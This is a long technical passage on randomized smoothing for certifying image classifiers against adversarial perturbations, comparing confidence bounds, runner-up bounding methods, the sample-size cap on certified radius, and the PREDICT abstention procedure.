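Simpler formulas for p_low exist, and several of them are also valid at every n. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. Writing p̂ for the vote share k/n, it gives

p_low = p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

Hoeffding's bound subtracts the same amount from the observed vote share however the votes split. That amount has to be large enough for p = 1/2, where votes vary most, so it is far larger than necessary when nearly all votes agree. With 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.0059 below 1, while Clopper–Pearson's is 0.00007 below.

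Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. The version that uses the variance of the sample itself, the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil, gives

p_low = p̂ − √(2S ln(2/α) / n) − 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance. For votes, S is almost exactly p̂(1 − p̂), which vanishes as the votes become unanimous. The last term remains. It is the price of having to estimate the variance from the same sample.

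The normal approximation treats the vote share as if it followed a bell curve:

p_low = p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 for α = 0.001.

This formula is not valid at finite n. The table compares the radii from all four at σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The first row is computed with the vote share in place of the true probability.

| Method | Valid at finite n | 99,000 votes | 99,900 votes | 100,000 votes |
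|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, no allowance | no | 1.163 | 1.545 | infinite |
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | 1.145 | 1.500 | 1.906 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 1.138 | 1.477 | 1.786 |
| Hoeffding | yes | 1.074 | 1.232 | 1.260 |
| Normal approximation | no | 1.146 | 1.505 | infinite |

With 100,000 unanimous votes, Hoeffding's bound certifies a radius a third smaller than Clopper–Pearson does. It would need about 720 million unanimous votes to certify the same radius, because its allowance for sampling error shrinks more slowly with n. Voráček notes that the width of a good binomial interval falls in proportion to √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α) / n) when both outcomes are common in the sample, and in proportion to ln(1/α)/n when one is rare. Hoeffding's bound never achieves the second, much faster rate.

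Empirical Bernstein reaches the faster rate, but with a larger constant. When the vote is unanimous, its radius is 6% smaller than Clopper–Pearson's with 100,000 votes and 15% smaller with 1,000. The radii with 1,000 votes are 1.232 for Clopper–Pearson, 1.051 for empirical Bernstein and 0.783 for Hoeffding.

The normal approximation looks harmless in the first two columns, where its radii are a little above those of Clopper–Pearson. The trouble is that its true failure probability grows as p approaches 1. With 100,000 votes and a nominal α of 0.1%, the bound exceeds the truth in about:

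- 0.14% of runs when p = 0.99
- 0.3% when p = 0.999
- 1% when p = 0.9999
- 37% when p = 0.99999.

In the last case the vote is unanimous 37% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so the lower bound equals 1 and the certified radius is infinite. Increasing n does not fix this, because for any n, the vote will usually be unanimous if p is close enough to 1.

There is no good reason to use anything but a binomial bound for votes. Clopper–Pearson takes one line of code and gives the largest radius of the three valid bounds in every column of the table.

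### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

A network's last layer usually gives one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. Counting votes uses only the highest-scoring class for each noisy copy. Averaging the scores over the noisy copies instead defines a different smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the highest average score.

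The radius formula still holds when the two highest average scores replace p_A and p_B. This follows from a result by other researchers that Cohen and colleagues cite. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise around x, then moving the input by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of that average by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The move can therefore lower the top class's value of Φ⁻¹ and raise the runner-up's by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. The top class stays ahead at least until ‖δ‖ reaches the radius R, which is σ/2 times the gap between the two values at x. Vote counting is the special case where the function returns only 0 or 1.

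Majority voting and score averaging can return different labels. Suppose f gives "cat" a score of 0.95 on 45% of the noisy copies and 0.48 on the others, and gives "fox" the remainder. Fox wins 55% of the votes, and its true radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.06. The average score for cat is 0.69, so score averaging returns "cat" with a radius of 0.25. Voting can also give the larger radius. If f gives cat a score of 0.9 on every copy, the vote is unanimous and 100,000 votes certify a radius of 1.906 at the same σ, whereas an average score of 0.9 cannot certify more than 0.64.

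Scores also require a different confidence bound. Clopper–Pearson requires every entry to be 0 or 1, so that the total is binomial, and averages of scores have no such fixed distribution. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note that earlier methods that averaged scalar outputs used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values between 0 and 1. They recommend the empirical Bernstein inequality when the scores vary little.

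How much the empirical Bernstein bound improves on Hoeffding's depends on the spread of the scores. With 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and an average score of 0.9, Hoeffding's bound subtracts 0.0186 from the average whatever the spread. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, empirical Bernstein subtracts only 0.0057, which raises the certified radius from 0.591 to 0.625 at noise level σ = 0.5. If the average is near one half and the scores are all close to 0 or 1, empirical Bernstein subtracts 0.0213, more than Hoeffding's bound does.

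Delattre and colleagues relate the spread of the scores to the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of the output under Gaussian noise is at most σ²L², so a network whose scores change slowly needs fewer samples. A small L does not guarantee a low variance for votes, because a tiny change in the scores can flip the winner. In one of their examples, a score centred on one half has a small variance, but the vote derived from it has a variance of 1/4, the largest possible. They leave L out of the confidence bound because computing it is intractable for common networks and upper estimates can greatly exceed the real spread. The sample variance in the empirical Bernstein bound measures the spread directly.

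For each input, the LVM-RS certification procedure chooses how to turn the network's outputs into class scores. The options are plain votes, softmax, and sparsemax, a relative of softmax that sets small scores to exactly zero. It combines these with 50 temperatures, which make the scores sharper or flatter. It uses a first batch of noisy copies to find the combination with the largest radius and a fresh second batch to compute the bound, for the same reason that CERTIFY separates selection from estimation.

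Delattre and colleagues tested LVM-RS on the networks of Carlini and colleagues, who place an image denoiser in front of a classifier and use votes with Clopper–Pearson. Both methods used α = 0.001. The figures are certified accuracies, with the best of three noise levels at each radius:

| Data and sample size | Radius | Votes with Clopper–Pearson | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, n = 100,000 | 0 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
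| | 0.5 | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| | 1.0 | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, n = 10,000 | 0.5 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| | 1.0 | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| | 2.0 | 25.5% | 27.4% |

The gains are around two percentage points at most radii and close to zero at some, such as radius 1.5 on ImageNet, where both methods reach 36.0%. The time per image is almost the same on CIFAR-10, at 7.1 seconds, and rises from 6.5 to 7.0 seconds on ImageNet.

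Any gain from LVM-RS comes from smoothing something other than votes, not from a better confidence bound, because empirical Bernstein is looser than Clopper–Pearson for plain votes. LVM-RS could gain a little more by switching to Clopper–Pearson whenever it chooses votes based on the first batch.

Choosing the scoring rule separately for each input can also invalidate the guarantee for attacked images. The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier using the rule selected at x keeps its label for all nearby inputs. Given an attacked image x + δ, the procedure does not see x and selects a rule again. If that rule is different, a different smoothed classifier labels the image, and the certificate does not cover it. Fixing one rule and one temperature for all inputs before certifying anything avoids the problem but gives up part of the gain.

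## Bounding the runner-up class separately

The standard procedure uses 1 − p_A, the largest possible value of the runner-up probability p_B, instead of estimating p_B. It therefore needs only one confidence bound, which can use the whole failure probability α. However, it certifies a smaller radius than it could whenever the remaining votes go to more than one class, and it certifies nothing when p_A is below one half.

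Cohen and colleagues chose the shortcut because they found that f's probability outside the top class was much more often concentrated on a single runner-up than spread evenly over all the other classes. If all of it is on one class, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the shortcut loses nothing. The same is true when there are only two classes, as in the hash matcher.

The table gives the true radius at σ = 0.5 when the remaining probability all belongs to one class, or is split equally between two classes or among ten. The shortcut can never certify a larger radius than the one in the first column.

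| p_A | One other class | Two equal classes | Ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.226 | 1.354 |
| 0.90 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.902 |
| 0.60 | 0.127 | 0.274 | 0.501 |
| 0.45 | none | 0.118 | 0.368 |

### A top class with less than half the votes

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and under noise f returns "cat" with probability 0.45, "fox" with probability 0.10, and each of the other 998 classes with probability about 0.00045. The smoothed classifier g returns "cat" by a wide margin. CERTIFY still abstains almost every time, however many samples it draws, because it requires the probability of "cat" to be above one half.

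"Cat" only needs a higher probability than each other class to remain the prediction, and the two-sided formula from the theorem uses this. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the probability of "cat" falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.45) − r/σ), and the probability of "fox" rises no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + r/σ). At σ = 0.5, both bounds equal 0.24 when r = 0.289, so the certified radius is 0.289 if the original probabilities, 0.45 and 0.10, are known exactly.

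The procedure needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. This is difficult because nobody knows in advance which class is the runner-up.

### Using the second most observed class

Voráček splits α between the two bounds and computes the upper bound from the class with the second-most votes, which may not be the true runner-up. He argues that the bound is still correct because a class with more votes than the true runner-up also has a higher upper bound.

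Let ĉ be the class that the selection batch picked, and let B be the other class with the highest true probability. B is unknown, but it is fixed before the estimation batch is drawn, so its vote count is binomial. A Clopper–Pearson upper bound computed from that count at level α/2 falls below p_B with probability at most α/2. The highest count among the classes other than ĉ is at least as large as B's, and a larger count gives a larger upper bound, so the bound computed from the highest count fails no more often. The lower bound on ĉ's probability also fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either bound fails is at most α, however many classes there are.

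A wrong pick by the selection batch does not weaken the guarantee. B is then the true top class, so the procedure can certify ĉ only if the lower bound for ĉ exceeds the upper bound for B. This can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is false.

The upward bias in a winner's count, which is dangerous for a lower bound, only makes an upper bound more cautious.

Cohen and colleagues note that if the two bounds add up to more than 1, replacing the upper bound with 1 minus the lower bound gives a larger radius without more samples. After this replacement, the method gives a smaller radius than the shortcut only because it computes the lower bound at α/2 instead of α.

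### Correcting for every class

A more cautious approach bounds all the classes at once. With K classes, the Bonferroni correction gives each bound a failure probability of α/K. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of these probabilities, α, whether or not the bounds are independent. For 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound's failure probability is one in a million. The allowance for sampling error grows from about 3.3 to 4.8 standard deviations, and the procedure needs about twice as many samples to offset the increase.

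Leo Goodman published simultaneous intervals for multinomial counts in 1965. They also give each class α/K of the failure probability, but they are two-sided and use a normal approximation instead of the exact binomial distribution. Each interval contains the probabilities q for which the observed vote share lies within z standard deviations of q, with the standard deviation computed from q itself. For 1,000 classes, z is about 4.9. A certificate uses only one end of each interval, which wastes half of the failure probability. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, writes the radius with separate bounds on the top two classes and cites Goodman for them.

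### Grouping the classes

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the number of bounds by grouping the classes. Their class partitioning method works as follows:

1. Draw the selection samples and find the two classes with the most votes.
2. Put all other classes in one group.
3. While the group has more votes than the second class, take its largest class out and treat it separately.
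4. Draw the estimation samples, and count the votes for each separate class and for the group as a whole.
5. Divide α equally among the resulting buckets, bound the top class from below and every other bucket from above, and use the highest upper bound in place of p_B.

A bucket's total probability is at least as large as that of any class in it, so an upper bound on the total also holds for each class. In the ImageNet experiments, the method typically ended with three to five buckets, so each bound used α/3 to α/5 instead of α/1,000.

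The method works badly when the remaining votes are thinly spread, as in the cat example. Of 100 selection votes, about 45 go to the 998 rare classes, nearly all to different ones. Step 3 removes about 35 of these classes before the group's total falls to 10 votes, the same as "fox". The other 963 classes still have a combined probability of 0.43, almost as much as "cat", so the method can certify almost no radius. If the 0.45 were instead split among nine classes with 0.05 each, about three would typically stay in the group, with a combined probability of about 0.15. The method would then certify a radius of about 0.22 with 100,000 samples, still well below the true radius of 0.289.

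The next table compares the methods at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 with 1,000 classes. The first two columns of radii use vote shares of exactly 0.45 for the top class and 0.10 for the runner-up, which give a true radius of 0.289. The last column uses a unanimous vote.

| Method | Failure probability per bound | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes | 100,000 votes, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.001 | abstains | abstains | 1.906 |
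| Second most observed class | 0.0005 | 0.212 | 0.281 | 1.894 |
| Class partitioning | 0.00003 (0.0003 if unanimous) | abstains | under 0.01 | 1.887 |
| Bonferroni, all classes | 0.000001 | 0.178 | 0.278 | 1.818 |
| Goodman | 0.0000005 | 0.173 | 0.277 | 1.746 |

In the cat example, correcting for all 1,000 classes reduces the radius by only about 1% with 100,000 votes, but by 16% with 1,000 votes. The loss is also noticeable for unanimous votes, where Φ⁻¹ is steep.

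Bounding the second most observed class always gives a radius at least as large as class partitioning does from the same votes. The largest bucket other than the top class has at least as many votes as the second most observed class, and partitioning computes its bounds at α/3 instead of α/2. Partitioning and the Bonferroni correction are therefore worth using only if the argument for using the second most observed class is wrong.

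### The dispute over α/2

Delattre and colleagues argue that Voráček's division of α breaks the Bonferroni correction, and that using α/2 instead of α/K gives incorrect coverage. Their appendix gives no numbers but describes a counterexample with a multinomial distribution, in which the probability of the event of interest can fall below 1 − α without the correction.

A certificate requires only the lower bound for the chosen class and the upper bound for one fixed rival to be correct. If each bound is computed at α/2, their failure probabilities add up to α, whether or not the counts are independent. Intervals computed at α/2 for each of 1,000 classes would not all be correct together with probability 1 − α, but the certificate doesn't require this.

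The objection is stronger when the same votes both pick the top class and supply the bounds, as in the setting Delattre and colleagues use for their formulas. The 2α limit for a reused batch does not cover this case, because the lower bound can be below 1/2. If the batch picks the true top class, the argument above still holds and the failure probability is at most α. The additional risk is that another class leads by so much that its lower bound exceeds the true top class's upper bound.

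If two classes are tied at 0.1 each, with many votes and α = 0.001, a false certificate requires one of them to lead by about 4.4 standard deviations, which happens in roughly one run in 100,000. The risk is greatest when two classes have probability 1/2 each, but a false certificate then has probability at most α, because one class's surplus is the other's shortfall. These calculations suggest that using α/2 for each bound is safe even with a single batch, apart from a negligible excess. With a separate selection batch, the proof is complete and needs no approximation.

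### How much radius it recovers in practice

Voráček compared the shortcut with separate bounds on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. Separate bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61, a gain of 22%. Varying the fraction of α that went to p_A made no significant difference.

The gain measures how far the shortcut's assumption is from the truth. If the remaining votes for every image had gone to a single runner-up, the two figures would have been almost identical. A mean gain of 0.11 over the whole test set is plausible. If half the images are labelled correctly, it requires a gain of about 0.2 per correctly labelled image, and at σ = 1 an input with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2 gains 0.29.

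The experiment is small, however, covering one network, one noise level and 500 test images (every twentieth image in the test set). Voráček says the set-up matches his experiment at σ = 0.12, which used a pretrained ResNet-110, except for the noise level. But the network was almost certainly a different one, trained for the larger noise, since a network trained at σ = 0.12 would label images very poorly at σ = 1. Testing at σ = 1 also favours separate bounds, because heavy noise makes the base classifier less certain and spreads its votes over more classes.

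Delattre and colleagues compared the methods at different noise levels, using 10,000 estimation samples on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (σ from 0.12 to 1) and 500 ImageNet images (σ from 0.25 to 1). With heavy noise, Bonferroni intervals over all classes certified more images than the shortcut, and class partitioning did about as well as Bonferroni. With light noise, the shortcut did better and partitioning came close to it. Partitioning beat both in some intermediate cases, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Delattre and colleagues did not test bounding the second most observed class at α/2, which would have given at least as large a radius as partitioning on every image.

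Separate bounds need no additional forward passes, since the estimation votes already include a count for every class. The only drawback is the smaller α for the top class, which lowers the radius of a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 by less than 1% with 100,000 votes and from 0.750 to 0.726 with 100. A developer can avoid most of this loss by choosing how to allocate α based on the selection votes. If nearly all of them go to one class, the procedure uses all of α to bound p_A and applies the shortcut. Otherwise, it splits α. The guarantee holds either way, because the selection votes are independent of the votes used to compute the bounds.

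## How the number of samples limits the certified radius

A finite sample limits the certified radius of every input, even one whose true radius is infinite. The true radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is infinite when p_A = 1, and Cohen and colleagues point out that this requires f to return the same class almost everywhere. For example, if f labels every image "cat", no perturbation can change the label. CERTIFY still gives a finite radius because we cannot prove that p_A is exactly 1 from a finite number of votes.

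### The radius cap

When all n votes agree, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n), so the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This is the radius cap, and only the randomized bound can pass it.

The cap also has a geometric meaning. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993. If f returned another class on one noisy copy in about 14,500, the vote would still be unanimous in 0.1% of runs, so the procedure can't rule this out. In the least favourable case, all those rare copies lie beyond a flat boundary. Gaussian noise goes further than 3.81σ in a given direction once in about 14,500 draws, so that boundary is 3.81σ away. Sampling reveals such a boundary only if at least one copy lands beyond it, and the cap is the distance at which all n copies fall short with probability exactly α:

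Φ(R/σ)ⁿ = α.

The table gives the cap for α = 0.001. The last column shows the smallest noise level, rounded up, at which a radius of 1.0 is possible.

| Samples n | Bound after a unanimous vote | Radius cap | Smallest σ for a radius of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.27 |
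| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.24 |

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius:

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(R/σ)).

| Radius | Unanimous votes needed (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |
| 6σ | about 7 billion |

Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ would require about 10⁵ samples, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) repeats this. The figure is right only as an order of magnitude, because 100,000 samples can't certify 4σ for any input and the true requirement is more than twice as large.

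### Why the cap rises so slowly

The bound approaches 1 quickly. Its distance from 1 is almost exactly ln(1/α)/n, so ten times as many samples bring it ten times closer. The cap rises slowly because the tail of the bell curve is so thin. For large z, the share of the curve beyond z is about e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Setting this equal to ln(1/α)/n and taking logarithms gives

z² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln ln(1/α) − 2 ln(z√(2π)),

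where z is the cap divided by σ. For 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the three terms are 23.0, 3.9 and 4.5. They leave 14.6, whose square root is 3.83, close to the exact 3.81. The first term grows fastest with n, so the cap eventually grows like √(2 ln n). At practical sample sizes the other two terms still matter, since √(2 ln n) alone would give 4.80.

The number of samples needed therefore grows by a larger factor with each extra σ of radius. It grows by a factor of 43 from 3σ to 4σ and by a factor of 110 from 4σ to 5σ.

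The failure probability α has little effect on the cap on the certified radius because it enters only as the logarithm of a logarithm. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles ln(1/α), which has the same effect as halving n. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the cap only to 3.91σ, which is a poor trade for allowing ten times as many false certificates.

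### The drop in certified-accuracy curves

Plots of certified accuracy against radius usually slope down gently and then fall to zero all at once. Cohen and colleagues explain that the fall occurs at the radius where all n votes agree. The cap predicts where the zeros appear in the results that Cohen and colleagues published, all with 100,000 samples:

| Data set | σ | Radius cap | Certified accuracy below the cap | Certified accuracy above the cap |
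|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 60% at 0.25 | 0% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 25% at 0.75 | 0% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.91 | 29% at 1.5 | 0% at 2.0 |

A zero in such a table gives no information about the network. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 2.0 is 4σ, so with 100,000 samples every classifier scores zero there, even one that is right on every noisy copy. The drop to zero is also steeper for better networks. Sun and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier trained with SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 37.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at 2.0.

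The cap also reveals misprints. In the summary of their best ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues attribute a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50. This is impossible with the 100,000 samples they used, because the cap at that noise level is 1.91. Their detailed results give 0% for σ = 0.50 at this radius and 19% for σ = 1.00, and Sun and colleagues found 19.4% at σ = 1.00 for a network trained in the same way. The summary therefore has the right accuracy but the wrong noise level. Anyone who chose σ from it would build a classifier that can't certify any image at radius 2.0 with that many samples.

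### Choosing the noise level

The cap sets a minimum noise level for each target radius. With 100,000 samples, σ must be at least 0.27 times the radius, and with 1,000 samples at least 0.41 times. These minimums assume that all votes agree, so a developer who wants to certify more than the easiest inputs needs a larger σ. Fewer samples therefore require more noise for the same radius, and more noise lowers accuracy on inputs that would have been certified only at a small radius.

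More noise also stops increasing the certified radius at some point. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses classes whose decision regions are bounded or cone-shaped. As σ grows, the certified radius first increases because it is proportional to σ. Then more noisy copies land outside the region, p_A falls, and the radius shrinks to zero. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius rose until σ was between 0.50 and 1.00, then fell.

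The turning point depends on the data. For networks trained on noisy images, Sun and colleagues report these average certified radii:

| Data set | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| ImageNet | 0.476 | 0.733 | 0.875 |

Resolution is one likely reason for the difference. Cohen and colleagues show that averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier built for small images at noise level σ can therefore run on images of twice the width and height at noise level 2σ. This doubles both its certified radius and the radius cap, with no extra samples. Part of this gain is nominal, because an equally visible perturbation of the larger image covers four times as many pixels and so has twice the L2 norm.

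The number of samples can decide which noise level looks best. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, the SmoothMix network trained at σ = 1.00 has a certified accuracy of 26.2%. The one trained at σ = 0.50 has zero, but its accuracy fell by only 5.6 points between radius 1.0 and 1.5. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 32% at radius 2.0, higher than the 26.2% at σ = 1.00. This is an extrapolation, and the curve may well bend downwards. Testing it would take well over 218,000 samples per image, since that number is enough only when the votes are unanimous.

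For networks trained on plain noisy images, the same calculation gives about 20% for σ = 0.50, compared with 19.4% for σ = 1.00, so the cap hides almost nothing there.

### Comparing results from different sample sizes

Two certified-accuracy curves are comparable only if they were computed with the same n or one has been converted to match the other. Published sample sizes range from 200 to 100,000, which cap the certified radius at 1.83σ and 3.81σ respectively. The curve for the same network at the same noise level can therefore end at a radius less than half as large in one paper as in another.

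Sun and colleagues describe a conversion that needs no new forward passes. It starts from the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with 100,000 samples per input. They work through the case of σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, for someone who can afford only 100 samples and accepts α = 0.01:

1. Find the smallest p_A that certifies the radius under the new settings. Here it is 0.81. With unlimited samples it would be 0.69.
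2. Look up the share of test images with p_A of at least 0.81. For their own CIFAR-10 network it is 31.6%.
3. Take that share as the expected certified accuracy.

The first step treats the vote share among the 100 new samples as equal to p_A, but the share varies from run to run. An input with p_A of exactly 0.81 gets the 81 votes it needs in a little over half of runs. By chance, some inputs above the threshold fail and some below it succeed. These errors mostly cancel if the test set has similar numbers of inputs just above and just below the threshold.

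One can also reverse the conversion to recover the distribution of p_A from a published curve if the original n was large, but only up to the cap set by that n. A curve made with 1,000 samples ends at 2.46σ and contains no information about which inputs could have reached 3σ.

Projecting results to a larger n is riskier. Cohen and colleagues plotted how certified accuracy on ImageNet would change with more or fewer samples, assuming that the vote shares stayed the same. That assumption can overstate the radius when the votes are unanimous. An input with p_A = 0.99999 gets 100,000 unanimous votes 37% of the time. Projecting that unanimous result to a million votes gives a radius of 4.35σ, although the true radius is 4.26σ. A real run with a million samples would almost certainly have included some votes for other classes.

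The loss also has a general bound. To certify a radius R₀ with unlimited samples, an input needs p_A above p₀ = Φ(R₀/σ). With n samples, the lower confidence bound is at most about z/(2√n) below p_A, where z = 3.09 for α = 0.001, according to *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024). Only inputs with p_A between p₀ and p₀ + z/(2√n) therefore lose their certificate. Seferis and colleagues average this loss over all thresholds p₀ from 0.5 to 1 and find that certified accuracy drops by at most about z/√n on average. The factor of 2 disappears because the thresholds cover a range of only one half.

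The formula limits the average drop to about 10 percentage points for 1,000 samples, 3 points for 10,000 and 1 point for 100,000. However, averaging evenly over probabilities gives very little weight to large radii. With 1,000 samples, all radii beyond the cap of 2.46σ correspond to thresholds between 0.9931 and 1, which make up only 1.4% of the range, so losing every certificate at those radii barely affects the average. The bound is therefore useful for radii up to about σ or 2σ, but misleading for 3σ.

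### What the sampling budget does to the average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) depends on the cap because the cap limits each radius in the average. Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily large ACR if n is large enough. If the data set has K classes and the classifier always returns the most common one, it is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and each of those inputs gets a radius equal to the cap. Its ACR is therefore at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))/K, which grows without limit as n increases.

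This theorem has little practical effect on most data sets because it requires so many samples. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 at σ = 1 with 100,000 samples. The best ACR that Sun and colleagues report at that noise level is 0.844. To beat it, the constant classifier would need a cap of 8.44σ, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ unanimous votes per image. Raising σ increases its ACR without extra samples, because noise doesn't affect a constant classifier. At σ = 2.5, it reaches an ACR of 0.95 with the usual 100,000 samples. Papers avoid this problem by comparing methods at the same noise level.

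The number of samples matters more in comparisons between real networks. Sun and colleagues built the classifier with the ACR of 0.844 to show how easily one can raise the measure. They discarded hard training images partway through training, showed the network easy images more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on the easy images. The table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 with that of a network trained on ordinary noisy images, both with 100,000 samples.

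| Certified radius | Trained on ordinary noise | Trained with a focus on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 16.1% |
| ACR | 0.534 | 0.844 |

The second network has a 58% higher ACR, even though it labels fewer images correctly. Much of its lead comes from radii above 1.5, the largest radius that 100 samples can certify at this noise level. ACR is the area under the accuracy curve, and the area up to radius 1.5 is about 0.46 for the first network and 0.51 for the second. With 100 samples, this limit alone would cut the lead from 0.31 to about 0.05.

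Most published rankings use the large sampling budget. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Such a claim may not hold for a user who can draw only a few hundred samples per input.

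Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements. If n and α are fixed, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. If the budget may vary, they should report the distribution of p_A, measured with a large n. One network is better than another under any budget if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs have p_A of at least p.

This criterion often does not identify a best network. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR in their comparison has the fewest inputs with p_A above any given threshold below 0.75. The distribution is also imprecise near p_A = 1. With 100,000 samples, p_A = 0.99999 and p_A = 0.999999 are hard to distinguish because both usually produce at most one dissenting vote, yet their true radii are 4.26σ and 4.75σ. The distribution is still more useful to publish than a single ACR figure computed with 100,000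 samples. A developer who plans to certify with 100 samples can work out from the distribution, but not from the ACR, which network will do best at that sample size.

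## Prediction and abstention when the vote is close

A classifier in service often needs only a label, without a radius. For this purpose Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, which uses a single batch of votes:

1. Draw n noisy copies of the input, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two largest counts, n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the chance that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B, in either direction. This chance is the p-value.
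4. If the p-value is at most α, return the class with n_A votes. Otherwise abstain.

The guarantee is that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

With 100 votes, two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a label for a split of 67 to 33 (p-value 0.0009) but abstains for a split of 66 to 34 (p-value 0.0018). After N tosses of a fair coin, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of √N, so as a rule of thumb the winner must lead by about 3.3 × √(n_A + n_B) votes. At this α, PREDICT needs at least 11 votes to return a label, because ten unanimous votes have a p-value of 0.002.

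The failure probability α limits how often PREDICT returns a wrong label, but not how often it abstains. Fischer and colleagues confuse the two when they write that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α. When an input's two leading classes are nearly tied, PREDICT abstains more than 99.9% of the time.

### Why testing the top two counts is enough

PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the winning class and to test it, which biases the winner's count upwards. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that a two-sided test needs no correction for this reuse or for the number of rival classes, even with 999 rivals in a 1,000-class problem.

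Suppose g's label is "cat" but "fox" wins the vote. If f returned these two labels equally often, each vote for one of them would be a fair coin toss. A split with a p-value of at most α would then have probability at most α, and half of that probability would come from splits in favour of "fox". "Fox" would be ahead about half the time, so the chance of such a split given that "fox" is ahead would be at most α. Since f actually returns "cat" more often, the chance is lower still.

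The runner-up in the vote may be a third class, say "dog". Then "cat" has no more votes than "dog", so testing "fox" against "cat" would give a p-value no larger than testing it against "dog". Testing against the runner-up therefore covers every other class. The harder part of the proof is accounting for the requirement that "fox" also beat "dog", which favours runs where "fox" got unusually many votes. Hung and Fithian show that requiring a clear margin over the runner-up more than offsets this effect.

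Only one class wins each run, so summing over the wrong classes bounds the chance of a false label by α times the chance that a wrong class wins, however many classes there are.

Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214, with eleven other answers behind them. Testing the split between Trump and Cruz against a fair coin gives a p-value of 0.006. This is enough to conclude at the 5% level that Trump was really ahead, without correcting for the other answers, but PREDICT at α = 0.001 would have abstained.

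The required lead depends on how many votes the top two classes have together, which helps when there are many classes. An older rule by Gupta and Nagel (1967) sets the lead from n and the number of classes alone, so the lead must be large enough for the worst case, in which two classes share all the votes. Hung and Fithian compared the two rules on a poll of 50 people where one candidate has 30% support and nine others split the rest evenly. Their test identified the leader about 30% of the time, and the older rule about 10%. With 100 votes, PREDICT returns a label when the top two classes have 35 and 8 votes and the other 57 are scattered, although the lead is only 27.

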